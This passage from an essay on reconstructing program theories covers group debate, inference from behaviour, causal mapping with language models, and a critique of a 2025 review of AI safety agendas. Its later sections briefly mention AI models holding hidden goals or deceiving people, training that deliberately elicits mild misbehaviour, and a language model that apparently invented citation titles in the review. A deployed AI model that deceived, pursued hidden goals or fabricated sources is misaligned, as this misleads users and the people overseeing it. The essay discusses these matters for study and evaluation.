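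In another experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey gave 201 employees and managers a decision to make in groups of three. In some groups, all the members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others, one member disagreed with the other two. Real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop people from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. This supports holding debates between people who actually disagree, as in strategic assessment. But it also suggests that like-minded groups who rate their assumptions alone may look only for research that agrees with them. The evaluator could reduce this risk by choosing the research reviews and giving every group the same ones.

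The main limitation of these experiments for reconstructing a theory is that they can't show whether debate brings out what people already believed. Judges rated the assumptions, which is closer to testing whether they were plausible than whether participants held them. Participants had also just received the business case, so they had no long-held theory about it to recover.

### Reconstructing a theory or creating one

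A successful synthesis may produce a theory that nobody held before the meeting. Suppose the health officials and head teachers agree that breakfast clubs raise marks by giving children "a calm, well-fed start". The health officials had previously credited the food and the head teachers punctuality, and calm was first suggested at the meeting as a compromise. The new theory may be more plausible than either original. But an evaluator who uses it to explain why the council chose hot meals over a games room two years earlier will misrepresent the council's reasoning.

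The obesity workshop has the same problem. Siebert and Myles describe it as "reconstructing" the program theory, but by their own account the team members had several theories and had never mapped how their partners' activities fitted together. The theory the team agreed on can't be the one that had guided all its members before the workshop.

There is a good defence of what the evaluators did. They were helping a team with a program that was still taking shape, and they believed it couldn't move forward without a consensus view. When a team asks other organisations to change, its members need to give the same reasons. If they then follow the agreed theory, it will become their theory-in-use, and a later evaluation can fairly test the program against it. This defence works as long as the report describes the theory as new and gives the date people agreed to it, but it doesn't help an evaluator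 who has to explain a past decision.

Participants may also agree less than they appear to. *Communicative action in practice* (2002) examines a 1998 conference on repetitive strain injuries that used Future Search, a planning process for large groups. Two opposed analyses came up, one emphasising consensus and knowledge and the other conflict and power. The structure of the process favoured the first, and participants adopted it without enough reflection on its disputed assumptions. An evaluator who saw only the final statement would not have known that there had been a rival theory.

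Rank can have a similar effect. A junior member of the obesity team who thought the promises were useless would have had to say so in front of the hostile senior staff. People may also keep quiet out of politeness. *Strategic Assumption Surfacing and Testing (SAST)*, a blog post by CSL4D (2019), suggests that unwillingness to reveal assumptions may be the method's main problem. The experiments offer little guidance, because students don't have to worry about promotion when they lose an argument to a classmate, and Fjermestad found that the experiments left out leadership.

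An evaluator can put senior staff in their own group, so that others can surface their assumptions without a boss present. To make the debate more objective, Chanin and Simko suggest that each group present the other's recommendations. This could also protect junior staff, who could explain an unwelcome theory without appearing to endorse it.

The most useful precaution is to record individual views before anyone meets. In the obesity team's free listing, people wrote their lists alone before sharing them, but the lists covered goals and expectations, and two people can want the same outcome while disagreeing about what will cause it. The evaluator should also ask each person why the activities will work and how sure they are of each causal link, then date the answers and keep them unchanged.

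After the synthesis, the evaluator can ask each person privately which parts of the agreed theory they already believed, which the debate convinced them of, and which they merely accepted. If four of the five head teachers merely accepted "calm", they will probably ignore it when they next have to choose between a cook and a playground supervisor.

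## Practice: inferring a theory from what people do

Suppose the five head teachers agree that breakfast clubs give children "a calm, well-fed start", and each then gets money to hire one more person. Four of them hire a playground supervisor rather than a cook. Their choice suggests that they still expect the benefit to come from order and punctuality, despite what they agreed, but it could also mean that no cooks applied.

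An evaluator who infers a theory from what people do is looking for their theory-in-use. According to a resource paper from ALARA, an association of action researchers, Argyris and Schön thought that few people know their theory-in-use differs from the theory they espouse.

Even trigger questions may miss the theory people act on, because many of them ask what someone would do in an imagined situation. In 1974, Argyris and Schön defined a person's espoused theory as the answer they usually give to such a question (quoted in *Chris Argyris*, an introduction to his ideas on the website infed).

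### Decisions, breakdowns and records

An evaluator who sits in while a school plans its breakfast club can usefully note the options people raise, the reasons that end a discussion and the objections nobody bothers to answer. A head teacher might reject a cheaper hall because children would have to cross a road to reach it, and then accept the caterer's menu without reading it.

A breakdown in a program's routine can reveal more about its theory than a planning meeting. The club normally provides food and supervision together, so its routine fits either explanation of why it works. When the cook is ill, the head teacher has to decide which to keep. A head who hands out cereal bars at the gate and sends the children away until the bell seems to be relying on the food, while one who opens the hall with nothing to eat seems to be relying on the supervision. But emergencies create other pressures,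 and the head might open the hall only because the parents have already left for work.

Records cover a longer period. Suppose the AI safety team tells funders that developers will use its auditing tools, but its calendars show no meetings with developers, its budget has no money for user support, and its last three hires were mathematicians. The team is behaving as if discovering the method is the hard part and somebody else will get it adopted. Abandoned work can be especially revealing, because a team usually has to decide to give up a project. If the team dropped one tool when it failed on large models and another when a rival published first, it may care about being original as well as useful.

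Some records are more trustworthy than others. Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, describes managers who "rounded out" sentences in their reports to protect themselves and avoid upsetting their superiors. As a result, an error that lower-level managers had known about for years cost millions of dollars and closed major facilities. Performance figures can also mislead. The European Commission guide cites a study of adult education in Sweden by Lindgren, who found that the official indicators missed important activities and that some indicators had no connection to any substantive part of the program's theory. An evaluator who infers a theory from such figures may recover only the beliefs of whoever designed the forms. Calendars and payrolls are probably safer, since people need them to be accurate to run the organization.

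### The two-column case

Some of the most revealing decisions happen in private conversations that an evaluator cannot attend. To study these, Argyris and Schön asked people to write out a difficult conversation in two columns, one for what each person said and the other for what the writer thought and felt but did not say.

Argyris used the method with the 15 top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation. He gave them some sentences that Y, a senior executive, had said to X, an older officer. X's work had fallen below standard over five years, and he blamed the firm for it. Y told X that he seemed to be "carrying a chip" on his shoulder and refused to discuss the past. The officers judged how well Y had done and gave him advice. They then wrote out, in two columns, the conversation they would have with Y about it.

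They thought Y had been blunt and insensitive. Argyris points out that their criticism contains a small causal theory: people who hear harsh judgments become defensive, and defensive people don't learn. When he told them that calling Y blunt would also be blunt, one officer replied that none of them would say to Y what they had written about him.

The conversations they wrote tested that defence. Five officers gave Y their verdict directly, and one began, "To tell the truth, I don't think you accomplished what you wanted to." The other ten began with questions. One asked whether there "might have been a way to let him know you mean it", a question that implied its own answer. Both groups had advised Y not to control the conversation or prejudge X, but both controlled their own conversations with Y and prejudged Y, apparently without noticing.

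Argyris inferred that the officers who eased in were acting on the theory that if you ask people the right questions, they will discover what you are hiding from them. He saw this as an instance of a more general theory-in-use, which he called Model I. People who follow it try to control the meeting, win, suppress negative feelings and appear rational.

The same person supplies both theories, so the evaluator doesn't have to compare one person's words with another's behaviour. But the conversations are imaginary, and much of the evidence that they would have gone badly comes from guesses about what Y might have thought. Argyris obtained the same results from 27 groups with just under 1,000 members, and found almost no variation in theory-in-use between rich and poor, men and women, or several cultures. If nearly everyone follows Model I, it can't explain why one school serves breakfast and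 another hires tutors.

To learn about a particular program, an evaluator can ask someone to write up a conversation about it in two columns, one for what was said and one for what the writer privately thought. A head teacher might write up a talk with a cook who wants better ingredients. In the spoken column the head writes, "Let's look at it next year," and in the private column, "Nobody comes for the food." The private remark is a belief about the program's mechanism that the head would never put in the minutes.

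The evaluator still has to interpret what the head wrote. Argyris describes interpretation as a ladder, with the words someone used on the bottom rung, their ordinary meaning on the next, and judgments such as "insensitive" higher up. "The head postponed the cook's request" is near the bottom, and "The head doesn't believe in breakfast" is much higher. The evaluator should report both so that readers can check whether the first supports the second.

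Victor Friedman brought this approach, known as action science, into program evaluation with his 2001 article *Designed Blindness*. The European Commission guide uses his phrase for what happens when practitioners and evaluators become so absorbed in a program theory that they describe every activity in its terms and start to assume it is right. Someone who has decided that the head teacher cares only about order can see the new supervisor, the postponed request and even the locked gate as confirmation. One precaution is to write down, before looking at the evidence, what the head might do that would count against the theory.

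### An anti-corruption program in seven countries

An evaluator can also start with a program's official theory and see whether people act on it. Klein Haarhuis and Leeuw (2004) did this in *Fighting governmental corruption*, reconstructing the theory behind a World Bank program against government corruption. The theory combined court and administrative reforms with efforts to raise citizens' awareness. They found that several of the program's core approaches, such as strengthening civil society and privatising state-owned companies, had unintended consequences. The evidence in the program's favour came largely from particular cases and depended heavily on conditions in each country.

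Klein Haarhuis then followed the program in Benin, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda. She read policy documents and interviewed experts to find out what each government had decided. The national action plans included only parts of the original program. Benin and Tanzania, followed by Ghana, had made relatively many and far-reaching decisions, while Malawi and Uganda had made none.

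Klein Haarhuis found explanations other than belief for why the governments of Benin and Tanzania acted more in line with the Bank's theory than those of Malawi and Uganda. Across the seven countries, governments decided more, and went further, when an issue involved only a few decision-makers and when international donors took part. Reforms also went further where citizens had more political and civil liberties. Tanzania's reforms seemed related to its heavy dependence on foreign aid.

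A government that depends on donors may set up an anti-corruption bureau because the donors want one, without expecting it to catch anybody. Another government may believe in the bureau but fail to get a dozen ministries to agree to it. Whether a government acts on a theory is therefore weak evidence of whether it believes the theory. How it treats the bureau afterwards would be better evidence. A government that expects its bureau to work has a reason to give it investigators and a budget even after the donors stop watching, unless powerful people fear what it would find.

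### What 600 permits showed

Petrus Kautto and Jukka Similä tested the theory behind Finland's Environmental Protection Act by examining permits, because any effect on the environment would take years to appear. According to the European Commission guide, the Act replaced five permits (on air pollution, water pollution, waste, health and relations with neighbours) with one. Kautto and Similä asked why a single permit should protect the environment better, and what features permits would need for this to happen. They then looked for those features in the more than 600 permits that the authorities granted in the first two years.

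The guide doesn't list the features, so this example is hypothetical. Someone might expect a single permit to work because an official who sees the whole factory can stop it from cleaning its smoke by flushing the waste into a river. In that case, the permits should contain conditions that weigh air pollution against water pollution. A permit that only put the old conditions into one document couldn't work this way.

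Kautto and Similä found that the permits had not changed as the theory assumed. This allowed them to say something about the law's effectiveness before they could measure its effect on the environment. The authorities might still change the permits, perhaps in response to the evaluation itself, so they did not treat the finding as a forecast.

The finding shows that the officials weren't carrying out the reform's theory, but not which theory they held. They may have had their own reasons for keeping the old conditions, or they may have believed in the reform and lacked the time to rewrite them. The guide also cites a Dutch review of 20 studies of how people carried out criminal justice programs, which found common difficulties such as poor guidance, staffing problems and trouble working together. An evaluator who mistakes the effects of such difficulties for signs of belief will attribute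 to overworked officials a theory they never held.

In *Lectio praecursoria*, a lecture given at the public examination of his doctoral thesis in 2006, Mickwitz describes another surprise from the same two years. The Act and the European directive behind it were based largely on the assumption that large factories were the main target, but farms were by far the largest category of permits. The permit numbers corrected the official picture of whom the law affected. They don't show that officials thought farms mattered most, because the law determines who needs a permit. They also don't show that farms caused the most pollution, since one factory may pollute more than many farms.

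### One choice, two opposite theories

Even when people are free to choose, their choices reveal less than they seem to. Let *p*(A) be the chance of success that someone gives project A, and let *v*(A) be the value the person places on that success. Suppose the person multiplies the two to compare projects that cost the same. If he or she picks A over B, an observer learns only that

*p*(A)*v*(A) > *p*(B)*v*(B)

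The observer sees none of the four numbers. As long as they are all positive, the inequality can be rearranged as

*p*(A) / *p*(B) > *v*(B) / *v*(A)

If the person values success at B at least as much as success at A, the right-hand side is at least 1, and we can conclude that he or she thought A was more likely to succeed. The conclusion doesn't follow otherwise, because someone who values success at A much more could choose A while believing that B has the better chance.

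Suppose Ana and Ben work on the AI safety team, and both choose to build the auditing tool rather than improve tests of how models behave. Their numbers are invented:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tool works | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value if it works | 10 | 40 |
| **Expected value of the tool** | **8** | **8** |
| Chance that the tests work | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value if they work | 20 | 10 |
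| **Expected value of the tests** | **6** | **6** |

Ana expects the tool to work and to help a little. Ben expects it to fail, but thinks it would be enormously useful if it worked. They disagree about which project is more likely to succeed and about which success would matter more, yet both prefer the tool by 8 to 6. Offering them the same choice a hundred times would not distinguish them. Finding out how much they would give up to work on the tool would not help either, since the difference is 2 for both.

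### Observations that separate the theories

An evaluator can learn more from smaller decisions that are worthwhile only if the tool works, or only if it fails. Suppose the team can train developers to use the tool before anyone knows whether it works. The training uses up 1 unit of value, and it adds 2 units if the tool works and nothing otherwise. Ana thinks the tool has an 80% chance of working, so she expects the training to add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units. That is more than it uses up, so she organises it. Ben thinks the chance is 20%, so he expects the training to add only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units and doesn't organise it.

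A backup plan has the opposite effect. Suppose it also costs 1 unit, but adds 2 only if the tool fails. It is worth 1.6 to Ben and 0.4 to Ana, so only Ben makes the plan. The evaluator can look for traces of either decision in the team's calendar and budget.

Other observations separate what Ana and Ben believe from what they value. If a colleague offers an even-money bet on whether the tool will work, Ana should bet that it will and Ben that it won't, because the value of the money doesn't depend on which project matters more. If extra computing time would raise the tool's chance of success by 0.1, it is worth 1 unit to Ana and 4 to Ben, so Ben should be willing to give up more for it. If the tool failed, Ana would be surprised and might rethink her approach, while Ben would have expected it.

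Each of these tests depends on assumptions. The training reveals what Ben believes about the tool only if he has no other reason to organise it. If he enjoys meeting developers, or hopes one of them will offer him a job, he may organise the training even though he expects the tool to fail.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result about inferring preferences from behaviour. They treated behaviour as the product of a person's preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Behaviour alone cannot determine which combination is correct, because an observer can make any preferences fit by choosing a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since some absurd combinations are about as simple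 as any that fit. The observer also needs assumptions about how people reason, which must come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

In ordinary evaluations, some of these assumptions are safe, like the assumption that Ben isn't skillfully working against his own aims. But the evaluator should state the less obvious ones, such as that the team considered the tests at all before choosing the tool. Evaluators can also ask people what they think. If Ben says the tool has a one-in-five chance of working and the budget shows that he paid for a backup plan, his answer and the budget support each other. If he says four in five, the backup plan is a good reason to ask again.

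### When there may be no theory to find

The table assumes that Ana and Ben have beliefs about both projects and act on them. Ana may have chosen the tool out of habit, because she wrote her thesis on the subject. Ben may be copying a laboratory he admires, or the only grant he could get may have paid only for tools. If so, the evaluator's numbers don't reflect their actual beliefs, and the reconstruction would make habit, imitation or constraint look like strategy.

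Argyris would dispute this objection, because he held that people design all their behaviour according to some theory, usually without knowing it. But his results don't establish that. If an evaluator may describe any habit as an unconscious rule, no behaviour could count as evidence that someone lacked a theory.

A better approach is to treat belief as one possible cause among several. The European Commission guide describes a method by the evaluator Michael Scriven that works much like detective work. The investigator lists the possible causes of an event, sets out the trail that each would leave, and eliminates those whose trail is incomplete. For Ana's and Ben's choice of project, the trails might look like this:

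- **Belief:** They change course when they get good evidence about whether the tool works.
- **Habit:** They carry on after the original reason has disappeared.
- **Imitation:** They switch when the admired laboratory switches, even without new evidence.
- **Constraint:** They switch when different funding becomes available.

More than one explanation may remain, and Scriven's method allows for joint causes. For example, Ben may have joined the project because of a grant and may be staying because of a belief.

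Hawkins (2020), in *Program Logic Foundations*, objects more broadly that people who treat programs as theories confuse science with engineering. Scientists try to describe how the world works, whereas a program is a proposal that a certain course of action is worth taking, and it draws on many theories. Once researchers have established that a vaccine protects against polio, for example, evaluators of a vaccination program can concentrate on whether staff deliver it properly instead of testing the vaccine again. Hawkins thinks even the phrase "theory incarnate" obscures what a program is.

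Hawkins is right that a program isn't only a set of causal beliefs. Ana's and Ben's choices depended as much on what they valued as on what they expected to happen. But a proposal to act also has causal premises, and people's conduct can help identify them. In one of Hawkins's own examples, a group plans to save Socrates from execution by bribing a guard to replace his hemlock with something harmless. Anyone who sees the bribe can infer that the rescuers expect Socrates to drink what he is given. Hawkins says they expect this because Socrates is a responsible citizen who will probably obey the authorities.

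The guide's account of realist evaluation suggests a reply to both objections. People who run a program are testing a theory about what causes change, even if nobody has stated it. The evaluator can therefore attribute a theory to them as a hypothesis, without claiming that anyone ever had it in mind, and check it against behavior that wasn't used to form it. If the four head teachers act as if order matters more than food, they would be expected to cut the menu before the supervisor when their budgets next shrink. Cutting the supervisor first would be evidence against the hypothesis.

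A successful prediction would justify saying that the head teachers act *as if* they held the theory. That may be enough for a council that only wants to know what they will do with next year's money, but a health official who wants them to improve the food also needs to know why they act that way. A good study might persuade head teachers who believe that food makes no difference, but if the school kitchens have no ovens, the official would need to buy them.

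## Many theories at once: causal maps, language models and a survey of AI safety

An evaluator can follow four head teachers through a year of budget decisions, but not 200 parents or several hundred researchers. To compare that many people's theories, evaluators often use causal mapping. They reduce each interview or document to a list of claims that one thing influenced another, then combine the lists into one diagram.

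### From sentences to a map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Read each text and mark every claim that one thing, X, influenced another, Y.
2. Record each claim as an arrow from X to Y, with the name of the person who made it and the words he or she used.
3. Merge labels that mean the same thing.
4. Count how many different people made each claim.
5. Trace the paths that lead from the program to an outcome.

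The table applies the first two steps to four invented sentences from interviews about a breakfast club.

| Source | Sentence | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | "The club gets my infants here on time, so I don't lose the first ten minutes." | Club → arriving on time; arriving on time → more teaching time |
| Pupil | "I'm never late now, because I go to the club." | Club → never being late |
| Cook | "They get a hot breakfast at the club, so they can concentrate." | Club → hot breakfast; hot breakfast → concentration |
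| Head teacher | "The oldest class gets through more maths in the morning, and that's why its marks are up." | More maths done → better marks |

"Arriving on time" and "never being late" mean the same thing, so the evaluator merges them. The arrow from the club to punctuality now has two sources, and the other four arrows have one each.

"More maths done" is harder to place. If the evaluator merges it with "more teaching time", the map contains a path from the club to better marks through punctuality. If the evaluator assumes that children get through more maths because they concentrate, and merges it with "concentration", the path runs through the hot breakfast. The choice of label therefore determines whether the map links better marks to punctuality or to food, although none of the four people connected the club to marks. Keeping the label separate is the most faithful option, but it leaves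 the marks unconnected to the club.

The path through punctuality has another problem, because the teacher was talking about infants and the head about the oldest class. Causal Map, a British company that makes software for this method, calls this the transitivity trap. If one person says that A leads to B and another that B leads to C, the evaluator can't conclude that A leads to C unless both are talking about similar circumstances. It is safer to look for at least one person who described the whole path.

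Large maps are unreadable, so evaluators usually drop the arrows that few people mention. In the example, dropping every arrow that only one person mentioned would leave just the arrow from the club to punctuality, which represents two of the six original claims. The cook's whole theory would disappear, though the cook may be the only one of the four who watches the children eat.

Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan, in *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*, call the share of claims that a map covers "coding coverage". They mapped what American online workers thought caused their country's problems, and a map with 11 labels covered 42 percent of the claims. One label, "International conflict", combined "military strengthening" with "military weakening", so readers could not tell which one worried people.

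The numbers on the arrows are also easy to misread. They show how many people made a claim, not how large the effect is, and there can be strong evidence for a weak effect. People may also not have reached their views independently. If five teachers attended the same talk about breakfast and concentration, their five mentions may all come from that talk. For small studies, Causal Map's *World Concern* recommends using counts rather than percentages and treating interviews and focus groups separately, because it is unclear how much weight a group should have as a source.

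### Comparing theories in Ghana

Once evaluators have a map of what participants believe, they can compare it with the program's official theory. Causal Map's *Does the evidence support your theory of change?* (2025) suggests using the elements of the official theory as labels and adding others only when necessary. Evaluators can then see which arrows appear in both, which appear only in the official theory, and which appear only in the participants' map.

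The town council's theory was that food improves concentration and concentration improves marks. The cook supports the first link, nobody mentions the second, and the teacher and pupil describe a benefit that the council left out. The missing link doesn't count against the council's theory, because conversations wander and perhaps nobody asked the cook about marks. Starting from the official labels can bias the result. A coder who has "concentration" on the list may be quicker to file the head teacher's remark about maths under it, which would make the council's theory look better supported than it is.

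*Does our theory match your theory?* (Powell, Copestake and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of comparison for a program that supported women with small farms in rural Ghana. Two Ghanaian savings and credit organisations ran the program with help from the charity Opportunity International UK, and hoped to strengthen the women's economic position through entrepreneurship. The evaluators wanted to know whether the women's views of what had changed their lives matched the official theory, and how the answer could inform the organisations' strategy.

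They collected the women's accounts with the Qualitative Impact Protocol, or QuIP. Its interviewers ask about changes in people's lives rather than the program's goals, and they may know little about the program. This makes them less likely to steer people towards the answers the program's designers hope for. They also work backwards through causes. If a woman says she can now pay her children's school fees, the interviewer asks what made that possible, and then what led to that.

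Ordinary results data can't replace such accounts. Opportunity International's *KM Update September 2024* (2024) gives figures for what appears to be the same program, which ran in northern Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2021. Of the women who borrowed, 75 percent increased their yields and 73 percent increased their income. The program addressed poor access to credit, social norms, and limited knowledge of farming and technology. A woman's income might have risen because of a loan, because of something she learned, because she gained more say in how the household spent its money, or because the rains were good. Her own account at least shows which of these she credits, although she may be wrong.

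Outsiders' theories can also leave out what local people care about. The evaluation of the Millennium Villages Project, also in northern Ghana, compared a theory that outsiders formed beforehand with one that the evaluators built afterwards from local people's accounts. Jupp and Barnett argue that the second theory led to a deeper understanding of the changes local people valued.

These comparisons mainly test whether a program's official theory is plausible. If the women in Ghana had credited the rain for everything, that would have been a reason to doubt the theory, but it would not have shown what the lenders believed when they designed the program. Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan accept that a program theory in their sense "need not be something that any person necessarily possessed". That definition is sensible for someone who wants to improve a program, but to recover the designers'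 theory, an evaluator would have to map what the designers said.

### Language models as coders

Causal mapping used to be rare in large studies because trained analysts need a long time to mark every causal claim by hand. In a paper published in the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology* in December 2025 (Causal Map, 2025), Steve Powell and Gabriele Cabral tested whether a language model could mark the claims instead.

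Powell and Cabral gave GPT-4 about 15 pages of interviews, containing 163 statements from three sources. The interviews came from a 2019 evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition program, and experts had already coded them by hand. They told the model to list every causal claim, leave out wishes and hypothetical statements, and quote the words that supported each claim.

A human then scored every link on four criteria: whether the cause and effect matched the text, whether the speaker had claimed that one influenced the other, whether the claim was a statement of fact rather than a wish, and whether the arrow pointed the right way. According to the summary by Causal Map (2025), GPT-4 produced 180 links when it chose its own labels, and 84 percent of them got a perfect score. When Powell and Cabral supplied some of the experts' labels, it produced 172 links, and 87 percent got a perfect score.

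The model's detailed map still differed from the experts' map. The two looked broadly similar only after Powell and Cabral grouped the labels under general headings and kept the most frequent links. Some difference is normal, because two human coders would also choose different labels. But grouping labels under general headings also tends to lose the mechanisms. The test was small, the interviews were relatively easy to code, and the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

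The model did worse on the interviews with American online workers. Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan estimated that these interviews contained 1,154 causal claims. GPT-4 found 1,024 links, or 89 percent as many, but that figure includes wrong links as well as right ones. Only about 666 of GPT-4's links (65 percent) got a perfect score, so at most 58 percent of the claims had a flawless link. The errors seemed random, except that GPT-4 made more of them on claims that human analysts also found difficult. The researchers consider this accurate enough to sketch how a group of people think, but not for an important decision that depends on a particular link. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones probably do better.

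A language model had also conducted these interviews. At the end of each one, it summarised the conversation and asked whether the summary was correct, as a quick participant check. The person raised no objection in 128 of the 163 interviews, and asked for a correction or expressed dissatisfaction in seven. Most of the others stopped before the summary. The lack of objections is weak evidence of agreement, because the workers had at most 19 minutes and little reason to dispute a summary that was roughly right.

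Many interviews will tend to outweigh random errors, so consistent errors matter more. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) describes a consistent error in several versions of ChatGPT. When asked to sort legal summaries by policy topic without guidance, the models tended to pick the broadest category. They overused "Law and Crime" until the researchers told them to choose it only if no other category clearly applied. A model with this bias might relabel the teacher's ten extra minutes as "better learning", and the map would no longer show why the club helps.

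*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) has separate labels for links that are too broad or too narrow, links that point the wrong way, and concepts that the model missed. Reversed links can be hard to notice. "Keen pupils come to the club" and "The club makes pupils keen" would produce the same two concepts, and only the arrow's direction would show whether the club had achieved anything.

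Fields also differ in how they write about causes. *Capturing causal claims* trained several language models to recognise causal sentences in social science papers, using 529 examples with a causal claim and 529 without. These models did better than ones trained only on general text.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study of whether papers on mechanistic interpretability claim more about causes than their methods can support. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help code 186 claims in 50 papers. They had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers, and 84 percent needed no correction, which left about seven that did. Powell and Cabral's test produced the same percentage, but the pilot's figure measures something different because its coding also involved judging how strong each claim was.

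The pilot study treated a hedged claim, for example that part of a model "may encode" something, as the same claim without the hedge but with lower confidence. That is practical for a survey, but a theory of impact can depend on the hedge. For example, a team that writes "our tools may find every dangerous tendency" is not telling developers that they can stop testing after a clean audit.

Asking the model for a quotation with every claim is a good protection against invention, but it limits the model to finding what somebody said. The unstated warrants that annotators struggled to agree on in the missing-premise experiments cannot be quoted, so they will not appear on the map unless an interviewer has already prompted someone to state them.

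### Extracting a theory and judging it

Even when a model lists a team's beliefs faithfully, someone still has to decide whether those beliefs are plausible. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models on something close to this judgment by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, worked out what question could have led to each, and added some questions of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals to answer these questions. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept a preference only if a researcher felt strongly about it and the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

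The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for random guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal that answers its question well may not be worth a year's work.

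The researchers' judgments are an uncertain standard. Before the discussions and the filtering, their estimated agreement was only 53 percent, so the 92 pairs are ones that people found unusually easy to agree on. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had little room to reason and could not search the web. Even so, an evaluator currently has much better evidence for trusting a model to list the links in a theory than for trusting it to pick the better of two theories.

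### A review of 70 research agendas

The consultancy Arb Research has tried to describe the theories of a whole field in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas, many with a short "theory of change". The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

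According to its *Methodology* page, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety used only public sources, including the papers of about 120 safety researchers and posts on two online forums. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, of which about 800 appear in the review. They used language models for one simple task at a time, such as discarding irrelevant links or assigning papers to agendas, and say they watched the results closely. When they found that the models had systematically missed things, they went through the links themselves.

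They also asked a model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, and tried clustering the papers automatically, but neither worked well. This task resembles merging labels in a causal map, where one decision about "more maths done" could change the whole theory.

Attributing a theory to an agenda is also difficult. The reviewers define an agenda loosely, as work with similar methods or aims, or with some social connection between the people involved. Some agendas have a clear plan, but the reviewers describe "iterative alignment", the tuning that most AI companies do to improve their models' behaviour, as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Nobody can say definitively what the theory of a leaderless agenda is, so a reviewer can at best write a rationale that many of the people working on it would accept.

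### Three entries compared

The entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who use fairly simple tools to read or adjust a model's internals, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. According to its theory of change, working on concrete problems lets them develop monitoring and control tools quickly, and these tools immediately help with problems such as detecting hidden goals. An evaluator could turn this into if-then propositions and test them, for example by checking whether projects that start from a concrete problem produce useful tools sooner. But like the invented safety team's sentence about audits, the theory doesn't explain what anyone will do after finding a hidden goal.

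The entries on steering (*Inference-time*, 2025) and *Inoculation prompting* (2025) contain less of a theory. Steering means changing a model's internal representations or its choice of words without altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In inoculation prompting, developers ask the model for mild misbehaviour during training, so that misbehaving in a small way doesn't make it behave worse in general.

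These methods work differently, but the two entries give the same theory of change, word for word. It begins with the view that language models don't seem very dangerous, then lists assumptions. One is that there are "no mesaoptimisers" (models that developed their own goals during training). Others are that it is hard for models to deceive people without practice, and that they learn roughly human concepts. The steering entry puts the list in quotation marks, which suggests that the reviewers took it from somewhere else.

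The list describes a world in which modest methods would be enough to make AI safe, but it doesn't explain how either method works. Inoculation prompting presumably works because a model told to cheat learns to follow instructions, while a model that cheats unprompted learns to be a cheat. An evaluator could test that explanation but could not derive it from the list.

It is also doubtful that people who work on steering believe everything on the list. As in Kilmann's exercise, a plan may require assumptions that nobody holds. Someone could think that some future models will be skilled deceivers and still want steering as one safeguard among several. They would need only a weak warrant, such as that steering prevents some harm in some models, but the list attributes a much stronger one to them.

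The papers listed under each entry give another reason to doubt that the theories describe what the researchers believe. Fabien Roger co-authored at least one paper under each of the three. If Roger believed all three theories, he would be assuming that models have no goals of their own while helping to develop ways to find hidden ones. A researcher can reasonably do both kinds of work, since nobody knows what future models will be like, so we can't infer a researcher's beliefs from the agenda.

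Evan Hubinger and 34 others wrote the paper on hidden goals, which the review lists under pragmatic interpretability. In his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, he wanted interpretability to rule out deception fully, a far more ambitious aim than building quick tools for concrete problems. He may have changed his mind since, or he may support the quick tools for his own reasons.

The pragmatic interpretability entry also lists ten people under "some names". Only three of them wrote any of the three papers below. The other seven include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A funder who wanted to know who holds the theory would have to ask them.

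### Invented titles

The reviewers sent their draft of about 80 pages to ten friends in AI safety, then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. This could catch many mistakes, but a quick expert review isn't a participant check, because an expert may approve a theory as a reasonable case for the work even if it isn't why he or she does it. The reviewers also contacted people from agendas that had published nothing that year, but asked them about missing outputs rather than their beliefs.

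The published survey contained some mistakes. AE Studio, a company with its own entry for "neglected approaches" to alignment, complained that the titles of all three of its listed outputs seemed to be invented, although the links were correct. The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, whose web address was a placeholder. AE Studio thought that a language model had made up the titles by combining themes from its real work, and that nobody had noticed. The reviewers had invited readers to report errors and promised to correct them.

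AE Studio could spot the false titles immediately because it knew what it had published, and any other reader could have found them by following the links. An invented belief would be much harder to catch, because a theory of change with no quotation or named source gives readers nothing to check it against, and the researchers may not object if it makes their work sound sensible. Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan's rule for interviews was to reject any claim whose quotation didn't match the original text. Applying that rule to the review would separate the theories that researchers had written themselves from those that the reviewers had supplied for them.

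The review is more reliable as a guide to what researchers publish, although it favours work that is easy to turn into a paper. The reviewers warn that leaving someone out is not strong evidence that their work is irrelevant. They estimate that the field is growing by about 20 percent a year and expect it eventually to become too large to list by hand. They have discussed updating the review continuously instead of once a year.

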